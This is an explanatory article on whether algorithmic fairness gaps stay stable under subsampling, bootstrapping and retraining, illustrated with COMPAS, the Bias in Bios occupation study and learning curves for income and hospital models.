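# Do fairness findings hold up under random subsampling and repeated training runs?

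## What a fairness finding is and why it changes from run to run

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes, usually two, such as likely or unlikely to reoffend. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether such programs serve some groups of people worse than others. A fairness finding is a statement that a classifier makes more errors, or flags more people, in one group than in another. A well-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts.

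Such a finding comes from one sample of people, in that case several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, and often from one trained model. A different sample of defendants would have given different percentages, and retraining the model might have too. The measure that the finding reports partly determines whether the percentages change enough to shrink the difference between the groups or reverse it.

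### The group measures

Suppose a classifier flags some people as at high risk of reoffending, and an auditor later learns who did. The auditor can then make a confusion table for each group, counting people by the classifier's decision and the actual outcome. The counts below are invented.

Group A, 350 people:

| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 140 | 60 | 200 |
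| Reoffended | 45 | 105 | 150 |

Group B, 160 people:

| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Reoffended | 21 | 39 | 60 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these cells.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged people ÷ everyone in the group | 47% | 38% | 9 points |
| True positive rate | flagged reoffenders ÷ all reoffenders | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
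| False positive rate | flagged non-reoffenders ÷ all non-reoffenders | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| Positive predictive value | flagged reoffenders ÷ all flagged people | 64% | 64% | about 0 |

Predictive parity holds when the positive predictive value is the same in both groups, which is very nearly true here. The gap is the difference between two groups on one measure. The group ranking is the order of the groups from worst served to best served on that measure. With two groups, the sign of the gap gives the ranking. Which end of the scale counts as "worst" depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Chouldechova mentions a score that US federal courts use to direct support to offenders under supervision, where a high score may bring a benefit rather than a penalty.

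The measures are not free to vary independently. If p is the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), PPV the positive predictive value and TPR the true positive rate, then

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A that gives 0.75 × 0.57 × 0.70, or 30%. If two groups have the same predictive value but different base rates, they cannot also have the same true and false positive rates. In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The company behind COMPAS could therefore show that its score satisfied predictive parity, while ProPublica, using data on largely the same people, showed a large gap in false positives. Resampling would not settle that dispute, because neither result was due to chance. Two audits that disagree may have used different measures, which is worth ruling out before attributing the disagreement to chance.

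### How far chance alone moves a gap

The false positive rates in the example are 30% of 200 people and 22% of 100 people. A different 300 people from the same population would have produced somewhat different rates. The standard error says how widely the gap would scatter over many such samples. For two independent groups with rates p1 and p2 and sizes n1 and n2, LibreTexts' *Difference of two proportions* gives it as

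√( p1(1−p1)/n1 + p2(1−p2)/n2 ).

The standard error here is √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.22 × 0.78/100), about 5.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed 8-point difference, from about −2 to 18 points. The interval uses a bell-curve approximation, which requires independent observations and, by the textbook's rule, at least ten people on each side of the decision in each group. The example easily meets this ten-person minimum.

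The interval includes zero, so the data do not establish that group A is worse off. If the true gap is 8 points, gaps from fresh samples of this size would scatter around 8 with a standard deviation of 5.3. Zero is about one and a half standard deviations below 8, so about 6% of fresh samples would show group A as better off.

Group B has half as many relevant people as group A and contributes over 60% of the variance, so doubling group B reduces the standard error to 4.4 points, while doubling group A reduces it only to 4.7. The standard error depends on the number of people in each rate's denominator, not in the whole group. The true positive rates are calculated from 150 and 60 reoffenders, so their gap of 5 points has a standard error of 7.2. If 5 points were the true gap, about a quarter of fresh samples would reverse the order of the groups. The ranking of groups in a single audit can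 therefore be fairly stable on one measure and unstable on another.

Small groups make this worse. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises the common practice of computing one gap and comparing it with a fixed threshold. When an auditor divides people by race, gender and age at once, the samples shrink, and the practice produces false alarms in small groups while missing real differences in large ones. Ferrara proposes calculating each subgroup's minimum detectable difference, the smallest disparity that the data could reveal. For the false positive rates above, this is roughly 15 points, if a conventional test must find a gap of that size four times out of five.

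Many papers report absolute gaps, or averages of them, and dropping the sign introduces a separate error. If two groups have equal true rates, positive and negative sampling errors cancel out over many audits, but their absolute values do not, so the average absolute gap stays above zero. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) calculates that this average is 2 points when both groups have a true rate of 50% and the samples are 500 and 2,000. With samples of 200 and 100 and rates near those in the example, it would be about 4. An auditor can treat this figure as a noise floor, the average gap that sampling error alone produces when the true rates are equal.

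Averaging over many audits does not remove the distortion. Ceross and Zhu consider an original model with no gap and an updated one with a gap of 5 points, and average the estimated change over ten reporting periods. The averaged estimates vary less than those from a single period, but they center on around 3 points instead of 5, because taking the absolute value inflates the original model's estimated gap more than the updated model's.

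### Where the changes come from

Sampling error in the test set is only one reason a finding might not recur. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) lists four sources of variation in the evaluation of a learning algorithm: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and wrong labels. Recent work on fairness audits adds a fifth, which is how a computer executes the finished model.

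Evaluation sampling variance is how much the gap would change if an auditor tested the same model on a test set of other people from the same population.

A model depends on which people are in its training set. Dietterich notes that adding or deleting a few training examples can greatly change some models, particularly decision trees. Even with the same training set, most neural networks differ from run to run because training starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) used the same division of the data in every run and changed only this randomness. Their fairness measure still varied widely between runs, mostly because of data order, while overall performance varied much less. They traced the difference to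 small groups, whose members' predictions changed most often. Training variance is how much the gap changes when someone retrains the model, on the same data or on a fresh sample.

The same model can give a person different scores on different chips or software, because it computes each score through long chains of rounded arithmetic and the rounding depends on both. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, explain when this can change a decision. If the classifier flags everyone whose score s reaches a threshold t, and a different way of computing shifts the score by δ, the decision can change only when s lies within |δ| of t. The effect on a group depends on how many of its members have scores that close to the threshold, and on whether the shifts all go in one direction or go both ways and partly cancel.

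The relative size of these sources depends on what one measures. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source at a time over 200 seeds, on five tasks that included image classification and text understanding. Resampling the data changed overall performance most. Random starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and data order and the search for good training settings each produced about as much as the starting weights. These results are for performance averaged over everyone and may not hold for gaps between groups. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) trained a speech recogniser with six seeds and found that error rates for the worst-served group spread 2.7 times as widely as the sampling interval around a single run.

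Two models may score differently on one test set and yet perform almost identically on the population it was drawn from, because each gets different individuals wrong. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, for overall accuracy among networks trained to convergence, the variance between runs in error on that population was about a twentieth of the variance in error on the test set. Some of what looks like training variance in a fairness gap may therefore be test-set noise. An analyst can check by enlarging the test set. If the models really differ, the spread between seeds will persist.

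When the test people are independent of the training process, the total variance of a measured gap is the variance of the models' true gaps plus the average sampling variance around them. Suppose the true gaps vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the sampling standard error is 5.3 points, as in the example. Retraining the model and testing it on new people each time would then give measured gaps with a standard deviation of √(3² + 5.3²), or about 6.1 points. Testing on ten times as many people would reduce the sampling part to 1.7 points but leave the 3 points from training unchanged.

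### What each procedure varies

Researchers rarely have a new population to sample, so they simulate one by reusing their data. Their procedures seem similar but hold different things fixed.

| Procedure | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap the test set | the people tested | the trained model |
| Subsample the test set | the people tested, with fewer of them each time | the trained model |
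| Bootstrap or subsample the training set, then retrain | the people trained on, and usually the seed | the test set |
| Draw a new split, then retrain | the people in both sets, and usually the seed | the pool of available people |
| Retrain with a new seed | starting weights, data order and other random choices | both sets |
| Rerun the finished model | hardware, software or arithmetic | the model and the people |

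Bootstrapping a dataset means drawing a new one of the same size from it with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. For a simple gap, bootstrapping the test set gives nearly the same answer as the formula for the standard error. It is more useful for measures whose standard error has no simple formula. Bootstrapping the test set doesn't measure variation from training, since every repetition uses the same model.

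Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, bootstrap the training set, train a model on each sample, and compare all the models on the same held-out test set. This shows which predictions depend on who happened to be in the training data. Because the test set is fixed, it doesn't show how the results would vary with a different one.

A new split randomly divides the data into training and test parts again, which changes both at once. Repeated splits share many people, so their results are not independent. Dietterich found that a standard t test applied to several random splits reported differences between equally good algorithms so often that researchers should never use it this way. Subsampling, which draws a random part of a dataset without replacement, also produces overlapping samples. At a sampling ratio of 90%, two subsamples share about nine-tenths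 of their members, so their fairness gaps will agree more closely than those of fresh samples would, unless the analyst corrects for the overlap. Finding the same ranking in a hundred such subsamples is therefore weaker evidence that the ranking is stable than finding it in a hundred fresh samples.

### Ranking, size and verdict

"The finding held up" can mean that the ranking, the size of the gap, or the verdict (the audit's yes-or-no conclusion) stayed the same. In the earlier example, the true gap is 8 points and the standard error is 5.3. The ranking is fairly stable, since only about 6% of fresh samples would reverse it. The size of the gap varies more, and half of the samples would show a gap below about 4.5 or above about 11.5 points. If the audit fails any model whose gap exceeds 5 points, this model would pass in about 28% of samples. The verdict can also be more stable than the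 ranking. If the true gap is half a point and the standard error is one point, nearly a third of samples reverse the ranking, but the model passes in practically all of them.

The verdict also depends on the decision rule. The observed gap of 8 points exceeds the tolerance of 5, so the model fails a direct comparison. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes two other rules. One certifies a model if the confidence interval for its gap contains zero, so the example model, with an interval of −2 to 18, would pass. The other flags a group only if there is significant evidence that its gap exceeds a tolerance. Here the group would not be flagged, because 8 points is only about half a standard error above 5. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) similarly has the auditor specify in advance which direction counts as harmful and the largest gap allowed. It seems wrong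 to treat a pass under either statistical rule as a sign that this model is fair, because the interval also includes gaps more than three times the tolerance.

The obvious response in a case like this is to collect more data. With two-thirds more people in each group and the same rates, the interval would just exclude zero. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) considers this response along with mitigating, monitoring and doing nothing.

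Even the method used to compute the interval can change the verdict. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of whether model updates had changed the gap in true positive rates. Replacing one standard bootstrap interval with another of exactly the same width, computed from the same data, raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. An auditor who chose the second interval because it gave more firm conclusions would also have had a larger share of them wrong.

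One simple measure of a ranking's stability is the share of repetitions in which a given group comes last. With four equally large groups and no true differences, each would come last about 25% of the time, so a share of 30% is weak evidence of a stable ranking, while 95% is strong evidence. This baseline shifts when group sizes differ, because a small group has noisier rates and chance alone will put it last, and also first, more often than the others.

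The other measure is Kendall's tau, which compares two whole rankings. For every pair of groups, one checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are k groups, then

τ = (C − D) / (k(k−1)/2).

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Four groups form six pairs. If two neighbouring groups swap places, five pairs agree and one does not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A variant called tau-b allows for ties. With only two groups, τ can only be 1 or −1, and a reversal rate of 6% corresponds to an average τ of about 0.87 against the true order. τ gives a swap between the two best-served groups the same weight as a swap between the two worst-served, but auditors usually care about the bottom of the list, so it is useful to report how often each group ranks last as well.

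### One model or the procedure that made it

Which of these repetitions an auditor should run depends on whether the finding is about a classifier or a learning algorithm. Dietterich draws this distinction with two examples. A company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells builds one classifier into it and needs to know how that classifier will perform. A company that sells an email program that learns to recognize each user's junk mail includes a learning algorithm in the program, and needs to know what classifiers the algorithm tends to produce.

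The same division applies to fairness. If a court or a bank already uses a particular model, only that model affects the people it scores. The auditor should therefore hold it fixed and measure evaluation sampling variance, by formula or by bootstrapping the test set. Many outside auditors could not retrain the model anyway. A smaller gap under another seed would not excuse the gap in the model in use, although it may suggest a remedy.

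A claim about a method, such as "this technique reduces the gap" or "large models are fairer", covers every model the procedure might produce. A single run is a sample of one, however many people are in the test set, so the analyst has to train repeatedly. Cooper and colleagues argue that fairness research should normally work this way, because a single model can satisfy a fairness measure while many of its individual decisions would change with another draw of training data. Their argument is strong for published comparisons of methods but weaker for audits of a system already in use, where the arbitrariness they describe is a further objection to the model but does not change its measured gap.

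Some cases need both kinds of evidence. A hospital that retrains its risk score every few months uses one fixed model at a time but relies on the training procedure over the years. Ceross and Zhu audit a completed series of updates, which they hold fixed, and note that the expected behaviour of future updates requires a separate evaluation. When an analyst measures several sources of change, there is a good case for reporting each one separately, because a single pooled interval would not show which one is largest. Ginjala and colleagues keep the spread between seeds separate from the bootstrap interval, and Zhang and Chu propose that auditors report two things separately: a verdict's range across different ways of executing the model, and its sampling uncertainty. The remedies also differ. Testing more people narrows the sampling interval, more training runs give a better estimate of a procedure's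 average gap, and an agreed hardware and software configuration limits differences from execution.

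## Predicting occupations from biographies: 200 models at four sample sizes

Recruiters and job sites use software that infers a person's occupation from an online biography. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for studying how such software treats women and men. It contains 397,340 English biographies from a public archive of web pages, covers 28 occupations, and takes each subject's gender from the pronouns. The first sentence of each biography states the occupation, so the classifier has to predict it from the rest. For surgeons, the gap in true positive rates is the share of women surgeons whom the classifier recognises as surgeons, minus the same share for men. The classifier tended to do worse on women relative to men in occupations with a smaller share of women. The correlation between that share and the gap was between 0.82 and 0.86 for three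 kinds of text model.

That finding comes from one split with 99,335 test biographies, roughly 500 of them by or about women surgeons. Companies usually have far less data, because labelling is expensive and many stop labelling once the model predicts well enough. Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023) therefore asked whether gaps measured on smaller datasets can be trusted, in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*

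They drew 50 random subsamples at each of four sizes (10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000) from a copy of the dataset with 388,862 biographies. Every subsample had the same share of each gender in each occupation as the full data, so every subsample of 10,000 contained 51 women surgeons. They trained one model on 70% of each subsample and held out the other 30%, for 200 models in total. Each model started from DistilBERT, a compact language model already trained on books and Wikipedia, and made five passes through its training biographies with the same settings.

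For each model they calculated three gaps, women minus men, so a negative gap means women do worse. The first, which they call group parity, is the gap in selection rate, the share of all women or all men whom the model labels as surgeons. The second is the gap in true positive rate, and the third, which they call predictive parity, is the gap in positive predictive value. They looked most closely at surgeons, 15% of whom are women, and physicians, 49.5% of whom are women.

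### Surgeons and physicians

All 200 models predicted between 72% and 86% of occupations correctly, which is respectable with 28 to choose from, but overall accuracy did not reveal that the gender gaps were unstable. At 10,000 and 20,000 biographies, the direction of a gap could depend on which biographies were sampled. Most models recognised women surgeons less often than men surgeons, but some recognised them more often. Most labelled women as physicians at a higher rate than men, but some did so at a lower rate. A company with one sample of 10,000 could therefore have reported a gap in either direction. The average gap also changed with the sample size.

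The gaps varied less in larger subsamples. At 120,000 biographies, the average gap was negative on all three measures for surgeons, as the researchers had expected, but positive on all three for physicians, which they had not expected. For software engineers, poets, architects, attorneys and nurses, the direction still depended on the measure, and more data would not resolve that disagreement, as in the COMPAS dispute.

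The results of their test of a remedy also depended on the choice of measure. They replaced every first name with "Camille" and gave all the biographies the same gendered words. Measured by true positive rate and selection rate, the gaps in both occupations shifted in women's favour, which narrowed the gap for surgeons and widened it for physicians. Measured by predictive value, the gap narrowed for physicians and widened for surgeons.

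The selection-rate gap varied least between subsamples. The paper gives its variance as about 0.01, against 0.1 and 0.2 for "GP and PP". GP stands for group parity, which is the selection-rate gap itself, so the 0.1 must belong to the true positive rate gap. The charts in *Is a Fairness Metric Score Enough to Assess Discrimination Biases*, a shorter version of the study by Jourdan, Pons and colleagues, fit this reading. For surgeons, the scale runs from −0.04 to 0 for the selection rate, from −0.4 to 0.3 for the true positive rate, and from −1.0 to 0.4 for predictive value. The three numbers also look like standard deviations rather than variances, since values between −0.04 and 0 cannot have a variance above 0.0004. If so, the gaps had standard deviations of about 1, 10 and 20 percentage points. The same slip appears in Jourdan's doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique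 des langues* (2024).

Based on these results, the thesis recommends the selection rate for small datasets, but this advice seems doubtful. At 10,000 biographies, the models labelled only 41 of 3,000 test subjects as surgeons, so the selection-rate gap could hardly exceed 3 points in either direction, and a spread of 1 point is not small by comparison. The gap for surgeons also kept its sign because 85% of surgeons are men, so even a perfect classifier would label more men than women as surgeons. For physicians, among whom the numbers of men and women are balanced, the selection-rate gap did change sign.

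Jourdan and colleagues say the selection rate is more stable because it counts all 41 predicted surgeons, while the other two measures count only the 30 of them who really were surgeons. That difference seems too small to explain a tenfold difference in spread. The denominators probably matter more, because the selection rate for women is divided by the number of women in the test set, and the true positive rate by the number of women surgeons alone.

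Their overview of how much the gaps varied leaves out any occupation that, in at least one subsample, the model never predicted for one of the genders. If a model labels no woman as a DJ, the predictive value for women DJs is zero divided by zero. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, call such cases "holes" and count how many each measure has. True positive rates, false positive rates and predictive values all have them. The selection rate has none unless the group is empty. Dropping these occupations was reasonable, but they are the ones with the fewest women or men. According to Jourdan, the full dataset's training data contain fewer than 100 women DJs, so a subsample of 10,000 would have at most about three. The gaps in the dropped occupations would probably have varied most, so the overview makes the gaps look more stable than they are.

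### Fifteen women

Most of the instability follows from how few women surgeons the samples contain. The full dataset has 2,002, or 0.51% of all subjects, which gives the approximate numbers below. The last column is the count that Jourdan and colleagues report.

| Biographies in the subsample | Women surgeons in the test part | Weight of one woman in the true positive rate | All surgeons in the test part | People labelled as surgeons |
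|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 | 6.7 points | 100 | 41 |
| 20,000 | 31 | 3.2 points | 210 | 115 |
| 50,000 | 77 | 1.3 points | 510 | 334 |
| 120,000 | 185 | 0.5 points | 1,240 | 903 |

The test set has only 15 women surgeons, so each one changes the women's true positive rate by almost 7 points. Models at this sample size recognised about 29% of the surgeons. At that rate, with 15 women and 88 men, the standard error of the gap is about 13 points, so a true gap of 10 points against women would appear reversed in roughly one sample in five. Overall accuracy looked sound because it is calculated from all 3,000 people and has a standard error of less than 1 point.

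The 13 points include only the variation from who happened to be in the test set. That is at least as large as the spread of about 10 points that the study seems to report, so the small test sets could account for most of the reversals. The reported figure is too rounded to show how much variation training added.

### The test step by step

The same test works for any dataset large enough to subsample. Sampling ratios, or shares of the full dataset, are a convenient way to set the sizes.

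1. Choose the groups and the measure, and decide what to do with subsamples in which the measure is undefined.
2. Choose several sampling ratios, including low ones, for example 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.
3. Draw many subsamples without replacement at each ratio. With 100 draws, an observed share of 90% has a standard error of 3 points.
4. Split each subsample into a training part and a test part, and train a new model with the same settings.
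5. Calculate the gap on the test part and record the group ranking.
6. Plot how often each ranking appears against the sampling ratio.

With two groups, the plot needs only one curve, showing the share of subsamples in which group A does worse. Four groups have 24 possible rankings, so it is easier to plot how often each group comes last.

Training one model per subsample, as Jourdan and colleagues did, mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the seed. Separating them also requires training several models on the same subsample. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compares 20 new splits with 20 training runs on a single split for estimating overall error. On simulated data, the 20 runs of a small neural network on one split improved the estimate about as much as doubling the test set. For ridge regression, the 20 runs did not improve the estimate, because training has no random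 element and every run gives the same model.

Some findings do hold at every sampling ratio. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) examines whether anonymising personal data before training widens the gaps between groups, using random subsamples of 10% to 100% of the data. The gaps were wider with anonymisation at every size. Finding this at 10% is good evidence that the effect is real, but the 90% subsample was likely to match the full data either way.

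### Why agreement among large subsamples proves little

Take a simple average over N people whose values have standard deviation σ. Its standard error is σ/√N. The average of a subsample of rN people, drawn without replacement, varies around the full-data average with a standard deviation of σ/√(rN) × √(1−r). The factor √(1−r) is there because each subsample already contains a share r of everyone in the data. Dividing this by the standard error gives

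spread of the subsamples = full-data standard error × √((1−r)/r).

Statisticians have long used this relation in reverse. The delete-d jackknife estimates a standard error by recalculating the result with d of the n observations left out at a time. The variance among these results is too small or too large, depending on d, so the method multiplies it by (n−d)/d (*The Jackknife Estimation Method*, 2016). Each subsample keeps a share r = (n−d)/n of the observations, so this factor equals r/(1−r), the inverse of the one under the square root above. *Sample size effects in multivariate fitting of correlated data* (2008) gives the same correction.

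The formula predicts how often two groups will rank in the same order in a subsample as in the full data. The table's values are based on assuming a bell-shaped spread and treating the gap as a simple average.

| Sampling ratio | Spread, in full-data standard errors | Agreement if the full-data gap is half a standard error | Agreement if it is one | Agreement if it is two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |
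| 0.75 | 0.58 | 81% | 96% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 1.73 | 61% | 72% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 57% | 63% | 75% |

A gap of half a standard error is almost no evidence of a real difference, yet 93% of the subsamples at a ratio of 0.9 would repeat its direction. An auditor who reported that "the ranking held in 93 of 100 random subsamples" would be accurate but would probably mislead most readers. Low ratios can mislead in the opposite direction. A gap of two standard errors is just large enough to be significant in a conventional test, but a quarter of the subsamples at a ratio of 0.1 would reverse it.

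A ratio of 0.5 is the easiest to interpret because half-size subsamples vary about as much as fresh full-size datasets would. The share of these subsamples that reverse the ranking is roughly the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, if the groups were equal. Half-size subsamples have a precedent in stability selection, a method for finding which variables matter in a statistical model. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes the method as drawing many such subsamples and counting how often each variable is selected. A later variant of the method also uses the other half of the data each time, so the two subsamples in a pair share no people.

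A subsample of 10,000 biographies is 2.6% of the pool, and by the formula its spread is about six times the full-data standard error. The reversals at 10,000 therefore show what a company with that much data would face, but they don't cast much doubt on the gap in the full dataset. The study also largely avoids the problem of overlap. Even at 120,000 biographies, two test parts share only about 9% of their members, so the variation between subsamples should be close to what fresh samples of the same size would give.

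Overlap matters more when results are averaged. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) separates the variance of an average over many splits into split noise and sampling variance. Split noise comes from dividing the data at random, and more splits reduce it. The sampling variance remains however many splits are used, because it comes from having drawn this particular dataset. Jourdan and colleagues used ordinary t tests to decide which differences were significant. If a gap behaved like a simple average, a t test that treated the 50 gaps at 120,000 biographies as independent would understate the standard error of their mean by more than half. Such a test can support a claim about this collection of biographies, but it is too lenient for a claim about the wider population.

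Nadeau and Bengio proposed a widely used correction for repeated splits of one dataset. With S splits, a test share q and a training share p, it estimates the variance of the average as the variance between splits times (1/S + q/p). Only the first term shrinks as the number of splits grows. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) misapplies the correction. It uses ten splits with a quarter of the data for testing, and multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + 1/3), or about 1.15, when the formula gives √(1 + 10/3), or about 2.1. With the smaller factor, the interval still shrinks towards zero as the number of splits grows, which the correction was meant to prevent.

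### Where the formula is only a guide

The formula describes an average over people whose values stay the same from one subsample to the next. Retraining breaks this assumption, because one model may correctly classify a surgeon whom the next model classifies as a photographer. A model trained on a tenth of the data may also have a different average gap from one trained on all of it. A change in ranking at a low ratio could then reflect a real difference between models trained on a little data and models trained on a lot.

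Training variance also persists at high ratios. At a ratio of 1, the formula gives a spread of zero because every subsample is the full dataset, but models trained with different seeds or on new splits of that dataset would still have different gaps. An actual plot may therefore show more reversals at high ratios than the table predicts.

Some results, such as rankings and yes-or-no verdicts against a threshold, also jump when the data change slightly. Shao and Wu (1989) showed in *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation* that leaving out one observation at a time gives wrong standard errors for statistics that do not respond smoothly to the data, such as the median. The remedy is to leave out more observations at a time as the dataset grows.

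Rankings are particularly hard to assess by resampling when groups are nearly equal. Suppose two groups are equally well served, so that each would come last in half of all fresh samples, but the data show a gap of one standard error. An ordinary bootstrap is centred on that gap and reproduces its direction about 84% of the time. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that a larger dataset does not generally fix this. Resamples much smaller than the dataset can. In the table, agreement for a gap of one standard error falls from 84% at a ratio of 0.5 to 63% at 0.1, much closer to the true 50%. However, small resamples also make real but modest differences look uncertain, and the analyst has to choose the size.

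### Fixed group shares

Jourdan and colleagues used stratified subsampling, which fixes the share of each subgroup in advance. A subsample of 10,000 biographies therefore always has 51 women surgeons, whereas with plain subsampling the number would usually lie between about 37 and 66. De-Arteaga and colleagues fixed the share of each occupation in their split, but not the gender shares within each occupation.

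Stratifying prevents a subsample from having almost no women surgeons by chance. But it shows only how the gap would vary among samples with exactly this composition, and a company that collects new biographies can't count on getting exactly 0.51% women surgeons.

Stratifying makes little difference to the true positive rate, because that rate concerns only surgeons, and having 45 or 58 of them changes its precision only slightly. The selection rate depends more on the sample's composition. For a perfect classifier, the selection rates are the shares of women and of men who are surgeons. If stratification fixes these shares in the test part too, that classifier's selection-rate gap is the same in every subsample, although it would vary among fresh samples. The stratified design may therefore have made the selection rate look somewhat more stable than it is. An auditor who wants to know how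 well a finding would hold up on new data should use plain subsampling and report how many subsamples had too few people to calculate the measure.

Very rare classes can prevent fully random subsampling. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) subsampled a dataset of nursery-school applications in which one outcome had only two cases. The training software failed without them, so the researchers put both back into every subsample. As a result, the subsamples could not show how much that outcome would vary.

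### Shrinking two sets at once

A smaller subsample provides less training data and a smaller test set, so the model has less to learn from and its gap is measured less precisely. The counts of predicted surgeons show that both happened here. With little training data, the models seldom predicted "surgeon". In the test parts of the 10,000-biography subsamples, they labelled about 40 people as surgeons for every 100 actual surgeons, compared with 73 per 100 at 120,000. The average gap also changed with size, and the design cannot separate the instability caused by poorer models from that caused by smaller test sets.

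Splitting the same biographies differently would separate the effect of training from the effect of test size. An analyst could set aside 100,000 biographies as a common test set, with about 500 women surgeons, and train models on subsamples of the rest. Because every model would be tested on the same people, differences between them would come from training. Testing one well-trained model on random sets of 3,000, 6,000, 15,000 and 36,000 people would show the effect of test size alone. Fitted learning curves, which track a gap as the training set grows, also work best with a large fixed test set.

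*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* shrinks a single group as well as the whole dataset, in steps from 10% to 100%. Varying the size of only one group imitates an organisation that collects more data on the group it is worried about. For surgeons, this would mean keeping all the men and adding women a tenth at a time. Increasing the number of women in a test part from 15 to 30 would lower the standard error of the gap from about 13 points to 10.

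## Income, hospital and book-review models: does a gap shrink with more training data?

More training data can change a gap, while more test data makes it easier to measure. A model that learns from more people usually makes fewer errors, and the errors may fall faster in one group than in another. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) proposed a way to predict whether a gap will close as the training set grows, and applied it to census incomes, deaths in intensive care and book reviews.

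### Noise, bias and variance

Their analysis starts with one person and many models, each trained on a different random sample. The optimal prediction for that person is the best one that the available variables allow. The main prediction is the one that most of the models make. Three quantities then describe the errors:

- Noise is the probability that the optimal prediction is wrong, because the data lack something that affects the outcome.
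- Bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, and 0 otherwise.
- Variance is the share of models that disagree with the main prediction.

Suppose people with a certain profile have an 80% chance of earning over $50,000, and 70% of the models predict that they do. The optimal and main predictions are both "yes", so the bias is 0, the noise 20% and the variance 30%. The average error is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80%, or 38%. This is less than the 50% that noise and variance add up to, because a model that departs from the optimal prediction is sometimes right by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the noise by 2q − 1, where q is the share of models that make the optimal prediction. Here that gives 0.4 × 20% + 30% = 38%. Where the main prediction differs from the optimal one, they subtract the variance instead of adding it. Squared errors of numerical predictions need neither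 correction.

Averaging these corrected terms over a group's members gives the group's expected error, N + B + V. The expected gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

The variance here is a part of each group's average error, not the training variance of the gap.

More training data reduces variance, a more suitable type of model reduces bias, and only new variables reduce noise. If the noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap only by adding bias or variance for the better-served group, which makes predictions for that group worse. Chen and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify in a hospital, and that developers should first find out whether more data would help.

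### A curve for each group

Bias and noise are hard to estimate directly when the data contain many variables. The method gets at their sum by varying the size of the training set:

1. Draw random training sets of increasing size, and at every size hold out at least 20% of the full data for testing.
2. Train a model on each set and average each group's error over 50 trials.
3. Fit the curve αn^(−β) + δ to each group's errors, where n is the number of training examples.
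4. Compare the groups' values of δ.

The term αn^(−β) shrinks as the training set grows, and β sets how quickly. The limit δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, consisting of noise and any bias that persists. The test set stays large at every training size, unlike in the biography study.

In the invented example below, group A's error is n^(−0.5) + 0.10. Group B's error is 3n^(−0.5) + 0.10 in the first case and 1.4n^(−0.5) + 0.18 in the second.

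| Training examples | Group A | Group B, case 1 | Gap | Group B, case 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 25% | 10 points | 25% | 10 points |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 17.5% | 5 points | 21.5% | 9 points |
| 10,000 | 11% | 13% | 2 points | 19.4% | 8.4 points |
| Unlimited | 10% | 10% | 0 | 18% | 8 points |

An auditor with 400 examples could not tell the two cases apart. In the first, the gap comes from variance, so it is sensible to collect more data from the same population. In the second, at least 8 points would remain however much of the same data the developer collected. The auditor could not yet say whether the model or the variables caused the remaining gap, but could try other types of model on the same data. Noise doesn't depend on the model, so a change in the limits would suggest bias. Neither result shows whether the gap is acceptable in the meantime.

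A gap can also widen with more data. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) compares a disparity in the population with the disparity that boosted decision trees learn from samples of it. It reports that the trees understated the disparity on average, and that the shortfall shrank only slowly as the training set grew.

### Incomes

The income data (the Adult dataset) describe 32,561 people from a US census. Chen and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict who earned over $50,000 without using gender as an input. A false negative is a high earner whom the model classifies as a low earner.

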